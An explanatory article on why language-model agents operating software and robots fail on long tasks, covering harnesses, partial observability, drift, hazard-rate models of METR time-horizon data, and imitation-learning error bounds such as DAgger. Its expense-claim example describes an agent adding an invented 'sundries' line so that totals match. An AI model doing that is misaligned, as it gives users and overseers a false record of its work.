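# Stability over long tasks when language models operate software interfaces and robots

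## How a language model operates an interface or a robot, and what stability means

A language model takes in text, and now usually images too, and produces text. Developers use it to operate software or a robot by treating part of its output as commands, such as clicking a button, typing text or moving an arm. People now use these systems for tasks that take tens or hundreds of actions in a row, such as filing an insurance claim or clearing a table. Stability over long tasks means that the system stays close to what its user intended from start to finish. A small mistake near the start can spoil the later work that depends on it.

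Software agents and robots run the same basic loop. The system observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and observes again. One pass through this loop is a step, or turn. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or time-out, and its record is a trajectory. For agents that use computers, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the loop in two lines:

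s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

a(t+1) ~ π( · | c(t), y(t))

Here s is the computer's state, a is an action, and T is the rule by which the computer responds. The feedback y is a screenshot or text taken after the action, and c is the rest of the model's context. The policy π is the model treated as a rule for picking actions, and the tilde means that the pick is partly random. The first line feeds into the second, so the system is always acting on the results of its earlier actions, including the mistaken ones.

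### Operating software

Most agents that operate graphical software work from screenshots. An alternative is the accessibility tree, which operating systems and browsers generate for screen readers and similar aids. It lists buttons, fields and menus with their names, roles and values. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) notes that it also includes elements not currently visible on the screen. Some developers draw labels over the clickable parts of a screenshot so that the model can name a label instead of a position. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), supports screenshots, trees or both, and optionally terminal output for command-line work.

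*SCALECUA* (2026) lists every action available to one such agent: several kinds of click, drags, key combinations such as ctrl+s, typing, scrolling and waiting. The model gives positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, which the surrounding software rescales to a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, so a click at (500, 500) lands on pixel (640, 400). Other agents write commands or short programs instead. A command usually returns text and an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, whereas a screenshot taken after a click includes no such code. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* adds that commands tend to have larger and less reversible effects. But clicking the button that submits a claim can be as hard to reverse as most commands.

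The surrounding software has a name, the harness, and it does a great deal more than rescale coordinates. A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, its context window, and between calls it retains nothing except what the harness puts back in. The harness therefore builds the context for every step, runs the actions, and handles checks, memory and retries. In a run of several hundred steps the full history does not fit. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe a harness with three devices for this:

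- When the context is nearly full, it replaces the oldest part with a summary and drops the images.
- It keeps a checklist of the plan outside the message history and inserts it again at every turn.
- It lets the main model hand a subtask to a second model call with an empty context, which returns a short report.

The summary and the short report save space by discarding detail that a later step may need. The checklist takes up a little space at every turn so that at least the plan is not lost in summarising.

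Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that recovery from errors and coherence over a long task are properties of the harness, not the model, because the model has access to the state of the run only through the context the harness constructs. They seem right about access, but recovery also depends on how the model uses that context. A harness can put a wrong figure next to the correct receipt, and the model may still fail to correct the figure in its next action.

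### Operating a robot

Robot builders use language models in two ways. In the older design, the model plans and calls ready-made skills. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes two early examples. SayCan filtered candidate skills by what the robot could do. In Code as Policies, the model turned an instruction into code that called the robot's functions.

*ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for robots that drive around and carry objects, uses a language model to plan and other software to check and carry out the plan. The model receives the goal, the robot's position, the object in its gripper, the outcome of the last skill and some retrieved notes. It returns a sequence of skills with arguments, drawn from a list that includes navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify. A fixed program then checks the plan, including whether the named object exists and whether the robot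 has the capacity to carry it. Ordinary controllers work out the path, avoid collisions and close the gripper, so the model never issues a motor command. The system commits to one skill at a time and records the observed outcome before starting the next.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, issues movement commands directly from camera images and an instruction. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes a text prompt, the positions of the robot's joints, and up to four camera views, each with up to six past frames spaced one second apart. It predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, in this case 50 commands long. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands before it switches to a new prediction. Most of the robots in that work run at 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, so a new prediction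 takes over every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulation benchmark, describes this as two clocks. In one of its set-ups, the arm receives a command every 50 milliseconds, while the network runs once every eight commands, or every 400 milliseconds. Each command is a displacement from the arm's measured position, so the low-level software accounts for where the arm is each time. If a cup slides sideways, however, that software has no information about the change, and the network gets none until its next query.

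The word "step" therefore covers very different amounts of activity. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which pairs a language model with a skill library, one timestep is the execution of an entire skill. VLA papers often count each motor command as a step. If a step means one pass through the loop, a VLA's step is one prediction and the movements the robot carries out from it. A single motor command is better called a "control step".

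Many current systems combine the designs. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model that plans, follows the video feed and tracks progress, and calls a VLA or a navigation program as a tool when movement is needed. π0.7 has a similar upper layer, a second policy that supplies short instructions such as "open the fridge door" as the task proceeds. In these systems, an error can start with the planner giving a wrong instruction or with the VLA carrying out a correct one badly.

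### What the observation leaves out

A screenshot or camera image does not show everything that matters to the task, a problem researchers call partial observability. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) divide a computer's state into an observation and a hidden component, and point out that an action can change the hidden component without changing the observation. For example, an agent may alter a configuration file while the screen stays the same, or tidy a folder as asked but silently overwrite files the user wanted to keep.

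Yang and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240. The cell may hold that number or a formula that currently produces it. Both states produce the same screenshot, so an agent cannot tell them apart from a single image, however well it reads the screen. Yang and colleagues propose reading the file itself with code. This works when a file or database holds the answer and the agent can find the right one. It gives no advantage when the task concerns appearance, such as the layout of a chart.

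The hidden part can also change without the agent doing anything. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes an expense claim in which the employee's details are in an earlier report and a new email changes the task while the agent is working. An agent that doesn't check the inbox again will miss the new email.

In robotics, the most common cause of partial observability is that something blocks the view. A gripper hides the object it holds, and a closed drawer hides its contents. One of the test tasks in *μVLA* (2026) is a shell game, in which the robot has to track an object through a shuffle it can only partly see. The last image is not enough to locate the object, but earlier images might help. In general, the best action under partial observability depends on the history of observations, so a policy that uses only the latest one cannot always choose it. *Benchmarking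 and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that two moments can also look alike when the robot should repeat a movement in one and go on in the other. For example, a robot that has to press a button three times needs to know after each press how many it has made.

Much robot research nevertheless sets the problem aside. In a footnote to *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) say that they treat the current observation as the complete state, which they call a common simplification that is not true in general.

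### Three things that can drift

Drift is a gradual departure from intended behaviour. It can occur in the physical state (or, for an interface agent, the software's state), in the system's record of the task, or in the goal. Two invented examples show how these kinds of drift can occur separately.

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim, and the hotel receipt is for 184.50. At step 8 the agent types 148.50 and the form saves it, so the state of the software is wrong. At step 30 the context is nearly full, and the harness replaces the early steps with a summary that includes "hotel entered, 148.50". Now the agent's record is wrong too, and the image of the receipt is no longer in the context. Even if the form were corrected, the agent could copy the error back from the summary.

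At step 45 the agent compares the claim with a card statement and finds 36.00 more on the card. It could reopen the receipt. If it instead adds a line for 36.00 under "sundries" to make the totals agree, it has begun to pursue matching totals instead of an accurate claim, which is called goal drift. The slip at step 8 was an error made while pursuing the right goal. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a reader of the trajectory may not know whether the agent added the sundries line because its goal had changed or because it guessed poorly what the 36.00 was for.

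In the second example, a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and its gripper closes a centimetre off centre. The cup turns slightly between the fingers as the arm lifts it. The arm sets the cup down on its edge and it tips against another cup, so the next grasp begins with two objects out of place. The physical state has drifted, although no record or goal is wrong. If a planner directing the VLA has noted "cup placed", the record has drifted too. The goal would also drift if, for example, the planner settled for clearing the shelf after two failed attempts.

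A VLA working alone seems less prone to goal drift, since it receives the instruction with every prediction. It can still do the wrong task. Ai and colleagues observe that a model will often ignore the instruction in a scene where its training data always showed the same behaviour. Such a model is wrong from the first movement, so this is not goal drift.

Both examples involve compounding error, in which an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely or larger. The figure 148.50 stays unchanged until a later step uses it, and it may be invisible in the meantime. The centimetre error, by contrast, leads to a tilt and then a collision through mechanics alone, usually in view of a camera. It also leaves the robot facing a scene unlike those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

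### Horizon and stability

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. The paper separates horizon from two things that people often confuse with it. Context length is how much text the model can take in at once, and long-term memory is whether the system keeps information from one step or session available in a later one. The three vary independently. A model with a short context window can complete a 500-step task if its harness summarises heavily, and a model with a very large window may start every session with no information from the previous one.

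Chen and colleagues treat horizon as a property of the task, not of the system attempting it. This convention is useful but not quite accurate, because the number of steps depends on what the system can do in one step. One minute of robot work at 50 commands a second is 3,000 control steps. The same minute takes π0.7 between 120 and 200 predictions, and a planner with skills might make only four decisions. *OSWorld 2.0* has a setting that lets a model issue several actions per step, which changes the number of steps for the same task.

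The other common measure of task length is the time a skilled person needs. The median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the model Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 actions per task. Human time allows comparison between systems that take different kinds of steps, but it is a poor guide to how many chances for error a particular system will have. A longer task has more of these chances, so an error is more likely even when errors do not influence one another.

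In everyday use, something is stable if a small push does not send it far from where it should be. A long run is stable in this sense if small errors fade or get repaired and the system continues to make progress on its task. The definition requires progress because an agent that clicks the same dead button for 200 steps would otherwise count as stable. A stable run can still include errors, as when an agent mistypes the hotel bill and corrects it before submission.

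Control theory, the mathematics of systems that respond to feedback, has a stricter definition of stability, given later with the theorems that rely on it. Zhang and colleagues borrow from it when they call a run stable if its expected distance from the states consistent with the goal never increases from one step to the next. For a cup and a shelf, an obvious way to start measuring that distance is in centimetres and degrees of tilt. It is much less clear what to measure for a half-finished expense claim, and deleting a muddled draft to start again would probably count as moving away from the goal.

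## Probability models of failure in long tasks

### Independent errors

In the simplest model of a long task, a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of success is 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a system can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

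H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at even odds | Success over 100 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% | 22% |
| 99.8% | 346 | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 74% |

When accuracy per step is high, the task length that a model has an even chance of completing is close to 0.69 divided by its error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds 35 steps, and the next half a percentage point adds 69, although it looks like the smaller gain on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

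Real tasks require high step accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps on *OSWorld 2.0*, and even odds of success over that many steps require p of about 0.9978, or one error in roughly 460 steps. Most users would want better than even odds, which sharply reduces the number of steps a system can take at a given accuracy. A system with 99% step accuracy can take 69 steps with a 50% chance of success, 22 steps with an 80% chance and one step with a 99% chance.

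Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. Their experiments contradict the independence assumption, since models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes (self-conditioning). The assumption that any mistake makes the task fail is also false whenever a system corrects itself.

### Adding recovery

If each step has a probability e of an error, and the system repairs a share r of errors before they do lasting harm, the effective error rate is e(1 − r), and a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. When e is 1%, repairing 80% of errors lowers the effective rate to 0.2% and raises the chance of success over 300 steps from about 5% to about 55%.

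Repairs add steps, but this lowers the success rate only slightly. A run of 300 steps with a 1% error rate contains three errors on average. If the system repairs 2.4 of them at five extra steps each, the run grows by 12 steps and the success rate falls only to about 54%. Irreversible errors matter more. If one error in ten is irreversible, r cannot exceed 0.9, and the success rate over 300 steps cannot exceed 74%, however good the system is at noticing its mistakes.

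The model also holds r constant, which is doubtful. In the earlier expense claim example, the image of the hotel receipt was no longer in the context by step 30. An agent that could have corrected the wrong figure at step 10 may therefore be unable to do so at step 50, so the effective error rate can rise during a run even if e stays constant.

### A constant failure rate

Step accuracy is hard to compare between systems because one minute of robot work can count as 3,000 control steps or four planner decisions. If the robot completes 99% of these minutes without a fatal error, its accuracy is about 99.75% per planner decision and 99.9997% per control step.

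Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, measures a run in time instead of steps. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the rate of failure per minute among runs that have not yet failed. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through t minutes without failing is e^(−λt). This has the same form as p^n, the chance of completing n steps when each succeeds independently with probability p. The success rate halves every ln 2 / λ minutes, an interval called the half-life.

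Most of the data for such models come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on each. The clock in this work is the time the person needed, and how long the model took does not enter. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

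P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity h is the model's 50% time horizon, the human time at which it has even odds. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, with a doubling about every seven months in between. When METR later enlarged the task suite, METR (2026) combined the new measurements with its older ones for early models and again found a doubling time of 196 days.

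Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task explains the data. One reason to expect this is that a task may be a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole. Doubling the task's length then squares the success rate, and an hour of work can be counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks without changing the result. A constant hazard would also mean that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

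The model predicts that the horizon at success rate p is ln p / ln q times the horizon at success rate q. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies 3.1 times. Ord's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which he considered close enough to the predicted ratio given the noise. That is reasonable for one model, but the gap is wider than predicted across the models generally, which suggests that they fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

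The constant-hazard model fits the human results even less well. People had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve may combine people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

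### The case for a falling hazard

A Weibull curve relaxes the constant rate by adding one parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the chance of still succeeding at time t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant when k = 1, falls with time when k < 1 and rises when k > 1.

Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The fitted shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Ord puts k at around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but k barely changed. These fits correct the visible fault in the half-life model, because a k between about 0.63 and 0.82 reproduces the four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

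The choice of failure curve greatly affects estimates of reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time) of 87 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 5 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord leans towards the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". That seems the right conclusion for anyone deciding whether an agent can safely file a hundred claims unattended.

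The fits alone cannot support the conclusion that the hazard falls as a task goes on. If it did fall, an agent that had worked for an hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each ten minutes of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each ten minutes of a hard one. These chances stay the same throughout a task.

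| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 81% | 25% | 53% |
| 40 minutes | 66% | 6% | 36% |
| 80 minutes | 43% | 0.4% | 22% |

Under a single constant hazard, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so 70% at ten minutes would become 49%, 24% and 6% at 20, 40 and 80 minutes. The success rate in the last column falls much more slowly because success on hard tasks declines first, leaving mostly easy tasks among the successes. Easy tasks make up more than nine in ten successes at 40 minutes and nearly all of them at 80. An analyst who had only the last column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works.

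*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the curve's β is at most 1. β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the range that Kwa and colleagues reported. The gap between the two horizons is therefore what one would expect if every task had a constant hazard and some tasks were harder than others, although it had counted as evidence against a constant hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

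A hazard that rises within each task can also produce the same curve. Zhao shows that this is possible for any within-task Weibull shape k at or above the pooled shape β, given a suitable spread of task difficulty. A pooled fit of 0.6 therefore establishes only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard (k = 1), Zhao's pooled fit gave 0.53.

### What repeated runs add

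Running the same task twice provides the missing information. In the table, the chance that two runs of a 20-minute task both succeed is 0.81² for an easy task and 0.25² for a hard one. These average 36%, which is also the success rate for a single 40-minute run. If each task has a constant hazard, the two rates match for any mixture of tasks, because two 20-minute runs have the same total exposure to failure as one 40-minute run.

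If the hazard rises during a task, one 40-minute task is harder than two 20-minute runs, because its second half is more dangerous than any part of a 20-minute task. Zhao shows that for Weibull hazards with shape parameter k, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. Two successes at 20 minutes are therefore as likely as one at about 28 minutes when k = 2 (a rising hazard), or one at 80 minutes when k = 0.5 (a falling hazard).

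In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when one model attempted the same task several times in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human and each run were an independent draw. Much of what looks like random failure on long tasks is therefore failure on particular tasks, which the same model would probably fail again.

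Zhao applies the two-run comparison to METR's two public data sets to estimate 1/k. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a rising one. No model in either set has a 95% interval entirely above 1, so there is no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks.

For the strongest models, the estimates instead suggest a rising hazard. In the older data set, five models have 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Runs launched together might agree because they share a fault unrelated to the task, such as a server problem, so Zhao also compares only runs from different batches. With this restriction, the estimates of 1/k are between 0.24 and 0.43, and all five intervals lie below 1. These estimates correspond to k between about 2.3 and 4.1, which would mean a steeply rising hazard if taken at face value.

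Results from the newer data set are less consistent. It includes models with much longer horizons, such as Claude Opus 4.6 at about 11 hours on Zhao's fit. Nine of the ten strongest models have intervals below 1 when the analysis uses all pairs of runs. Only five allow a comparison between batches, and three of those have intervals below 1 in that comparison. When Zhao keeps only the tasks for which METR timed people directly, and drops those with expert estimates, none of the ten has an interval below 1. The two data sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent evidence.

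Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and takes responsibility for having checked the results. The central relation is easy to check by hand for a constant hazard, as above. The assumptions are a bigger difficulty. The method requires that the spread of difficulty be the same at every task length and that runs of a given task be independent of each other. Using k to describe what happens during a task also requires that a 20-minute task behave like the first 20 minutes of a longer one.

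The design of the long tasks in the suite gives a reason to doubt that last assumption. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by someone who has worked with METR, explains that these tasks are meant to resist division into short ones, so a ten-hour task should not be ten one-hour tasks in a row. If the tasks meet that aim, k above 1 may only mean that the demands on the model grow faster than the time a person needs.

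The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Across METR's 228 newer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Zhao acknowledges that existing data cannot show whether the hazard rises during a task or human time measures difficulty badly. Finding out would require an experiment that runs the same task several times at each of several lengths, preferably with deliberately inserted errors.

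### Competing explanations of failure on long tasks

The same essay sets out five reasons why models might do worse on long tasks:

- Long tasks are less well defined and need judgment or taste.
- They need specialised knowledge that the model may lack.
- They take more steps, so there are more opportunities for chance failure.
- They lead the model into situations unlike its training, including a context that contains its own errors.
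- They require it to manage time and other resources, and to give up on approaches that are failing.

Only the chance-failure explanation leads to p^n. Missing knowledge or poor judgment would make a model fail the same task on every attempt, which fits the agreement between runs better than accumulating slips do. Unfamiliar situations and a context full of errors would make the hazard rise during the run. According to the essay, chance failure is definitely part of the explanation, but human minutes should not be treated as proportional to a model's steps, and chance by itself cannot explain why horizons differ so much between kinds of work. The essay also treats a falling failure rate as evidence against the constant-hazard model, but Zhao's argument removes most of the force of that objection.

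Kwa and colleagues classified a small number of failed runs by hand, and most of the failures were not isolated slips. Of 32 failed runs by o1, half ended because the agent abandoned the task too early, and only two involved repeating failed actions. Repeating failed actions was GPT-4's most common fault, accounting for 12 of its 31 failures. Both models are now old, and o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4, so the proportions may not carry over. Even so, giving up early does not fit well with a model in which each step has the same small chance of going wrong.

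In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues call independent compounding, in which each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the whole task with probability p^n, "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They cite coding agents whose trajectories show measurable signs of strain before they fail, so the chance of failure depends on what came before. They also describe Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens (pieces of text). The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, with no clear connection to the context window filling up. Two systems can have the same average success over 300 steps even if one makes scattered errors and the other works almost perfectly until it goes badly wrong. The p^n model cannot distinguish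 these two patterns, which would need different stability measures.

### Evidence beyond software tasks

Almost all of these results are based on METR's tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Such tasks usually come with text feedback and automatic scoring. An agent that operates a graphical interface gets less text feedback, and a robot often gets neither text feedback nor automatic scoring.

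METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering nine benchmarks and measuring task length in human time for most of them. In early 2025, models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions. On OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks of computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most. These were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

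One possible reason for the failures is inaccurate mouse clicks, to which OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can work from the text of the page instead of a screenshot.

The figures for computer use are rough because METR had only overall scores for many of the benchmarks, including OSWorld. One overall score cannot determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so METR took the slope from its software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The comparison therefore assumes a relation between length and failure, although this relation is what one would most like to test for interfaces. METR listed success rates for individual OSWorld tasks among the data it still wanted.

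Newer evidence confirms that task length affects success on software interfaces, but it doesn't establish how success rates change with length. According to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, the best agents complete almost none of the longest *OSWorld 2.0* workflows. METR still expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements.

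Length has little effect on success in some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large increase in length. METR suspects that questions about longer videos do not take more steps to answer. This supports the idea behind p^n, that length should reduce success only when it adds steps that must all succeed. By the same reasoning, a robot that holds a tray still for ten minutes may be less likely to fail than one that makes five grasps in one minute.

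Tesla's driving software is the closest thing to robotics in METR's comparison. METR measured its typical time between failures, which doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than the time horizons on software tasks. METR had no results for robot arms but listed RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, as data to collect.

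## What imitation-learning and control theory prove about growing errors

The probability models show what follows from a given failure rate, but not why one error should lead to more. Theorists have proved bounds on how fast errors can grow in systems that learn from demonstrations. These bounds differ sharply between a system that picks menu items and one that moves a robot arm.

### The cost of copying an expert

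Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, who may be a person or another program. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs. But unlike a wrong label, which doesn't affect the next photograph, a robot's wrong movement changes what its camera shows at the next step.

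Recordings of an expert cover only the situations the expert reached. A skilled person who puts a hundred cups on a shelf rarely leaves one leaning on another, so the data contain few examples of leaning cups or how to straighten them. If a robot trained on these recordings leaves a cup leaning, it has to act in a situation it has almost no training for. This is called distribution shift, and a low error rate in the expert's situations does not guarantee a low error rate after the shift.

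Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the learner's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert, in the situations the expert visits. Then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + εT²

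The argument is short in outline. Until its first error, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations like those in the demonstrations. If ε_t is the chance of a disagreement at step t in such situations, the first error comes at step t with probability at most ε_t. After that, the argument assumes nothing about the learner and charges the maximum cost for each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over the run gives

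Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = εT²

With an error rate ε of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and 90 over 300 steps, so tripling the number of steps T multiplies the bound by nine. If each error cost 1 and did not affect later steps, the expected extra cost would be 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.3 over 300. The bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, because the total cost cannot exceed T.

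Real systems need not do this badly, but some problems do produce quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. At test time it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes can then be

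T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

For ε = 0.1%, this comes to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 37 in 300. Language models learn in a similar way, from text in which the preceding words are always the original author's.

The square comes from counting loss at every step. If a run counts only as a success or a failure, its total loss cannot exceed 1, and the same argument gives a failure probability of at most εT. This is no worse than the p^n model, which already treats every mistake as fatal. For pass-or-fail tasks, distribution shift matters mainly because it makes recovery from mistakes less likely, since a learner that has rarely seen a form filled in wrongly has had little training in correcting one.

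### DAgger

One remedy is to collect training data in the situations that the learner's own errors create. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that do this, but one needs a separate policy for every time step and the other ends with a random mixture of policies, some worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced them with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
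2. The current policy performs the task, and the developers record every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert states what action they would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The developers add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

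In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and may otherwise often end up in situations that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee uses a different ε, the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the learner itself reaches. It also uses a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. This bound comes from comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the learner errs at that step, and then at most u, so on average it adds at most uε. T such moves turn a run by the expert alone into one by the learner alone.

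If the expert needs five extra steps to recover from a mistake (u = 5) and ε is 0.1%, DAgger's extra cost over 300 steps is at most 1.5, compared with a bound of 90 for plain copying. This improvement depends on u staying small as the task gets longer. It is small for a mistyped figure in an unsent draft, but for a broken cup or a submitted claim it can be as large as T, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain copying's.

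Ross and colleagues also showed that the procedure finds a policy with a low error rate in the situations that policy itself encounters. Each round tests the current policy on data that policy has just generated. Over many rounds, the average of these scores comes close to the score of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, a property called "no regret". At least one of the policies must do as well as the average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T.

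This proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which neural network training does not generally provide. The two values of ε are also not interchangeable, because under DAgger one policy has to match the expert in both tidy and messy situations, which may be harder than matching it only in tidy ones.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, which could label as many situations as the researchers wanted. When the expert is a person, step 3 takes the most work, because someone has to look at hundreds of forms with mistakes in them and say what to do about each.

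### When plain copying does not get worse with length

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the view that errors grow quadratically with task length. They showed that under certain conditions plain behaviour cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer, even if no expert labels the learner's mistakes. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task grows, whereas Foster and his co-authors hold the number of complete demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration contains more examples to learn from.

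A simplified version of the argument needs only a few lines. Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction q of complete runs. The chance that it matches n demonstrations perfectly is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). With probability at least 1 − d, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations therefore has

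q ≤ ln(M/d) / n

The bound on q does not depend on the task length, T. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, q is at most 1.8%, whether a run has ten steps or a thousand. The implied error rate per step, ε, falls in proportion to 1/T, so εT² grows only linearly with T. On a pass-or-fail task, the bound on the failure rate does not grow with T.

Log loss extends this to neural networks and to experts who vary their actions. The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Summed over a demonstration, it measures how probable the model made the whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete runs and not just single steps. In two simulated environments, the gap between model and expert did not grow with horizon.

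| Condition | Does a language model choosing discrete actions meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training minimises log loss on the expert's actions | Usually, when developers train it on demonstrations |
| The set of possible policies does not grow with the task's length | Yes, because the same weights serve every step |
| The total reward for a run has a fixed range | Yes for pass-or-fail tasks, but not if every step adds its own cost |
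| The model can represent the expert's policy from what it observes | Doubtful |
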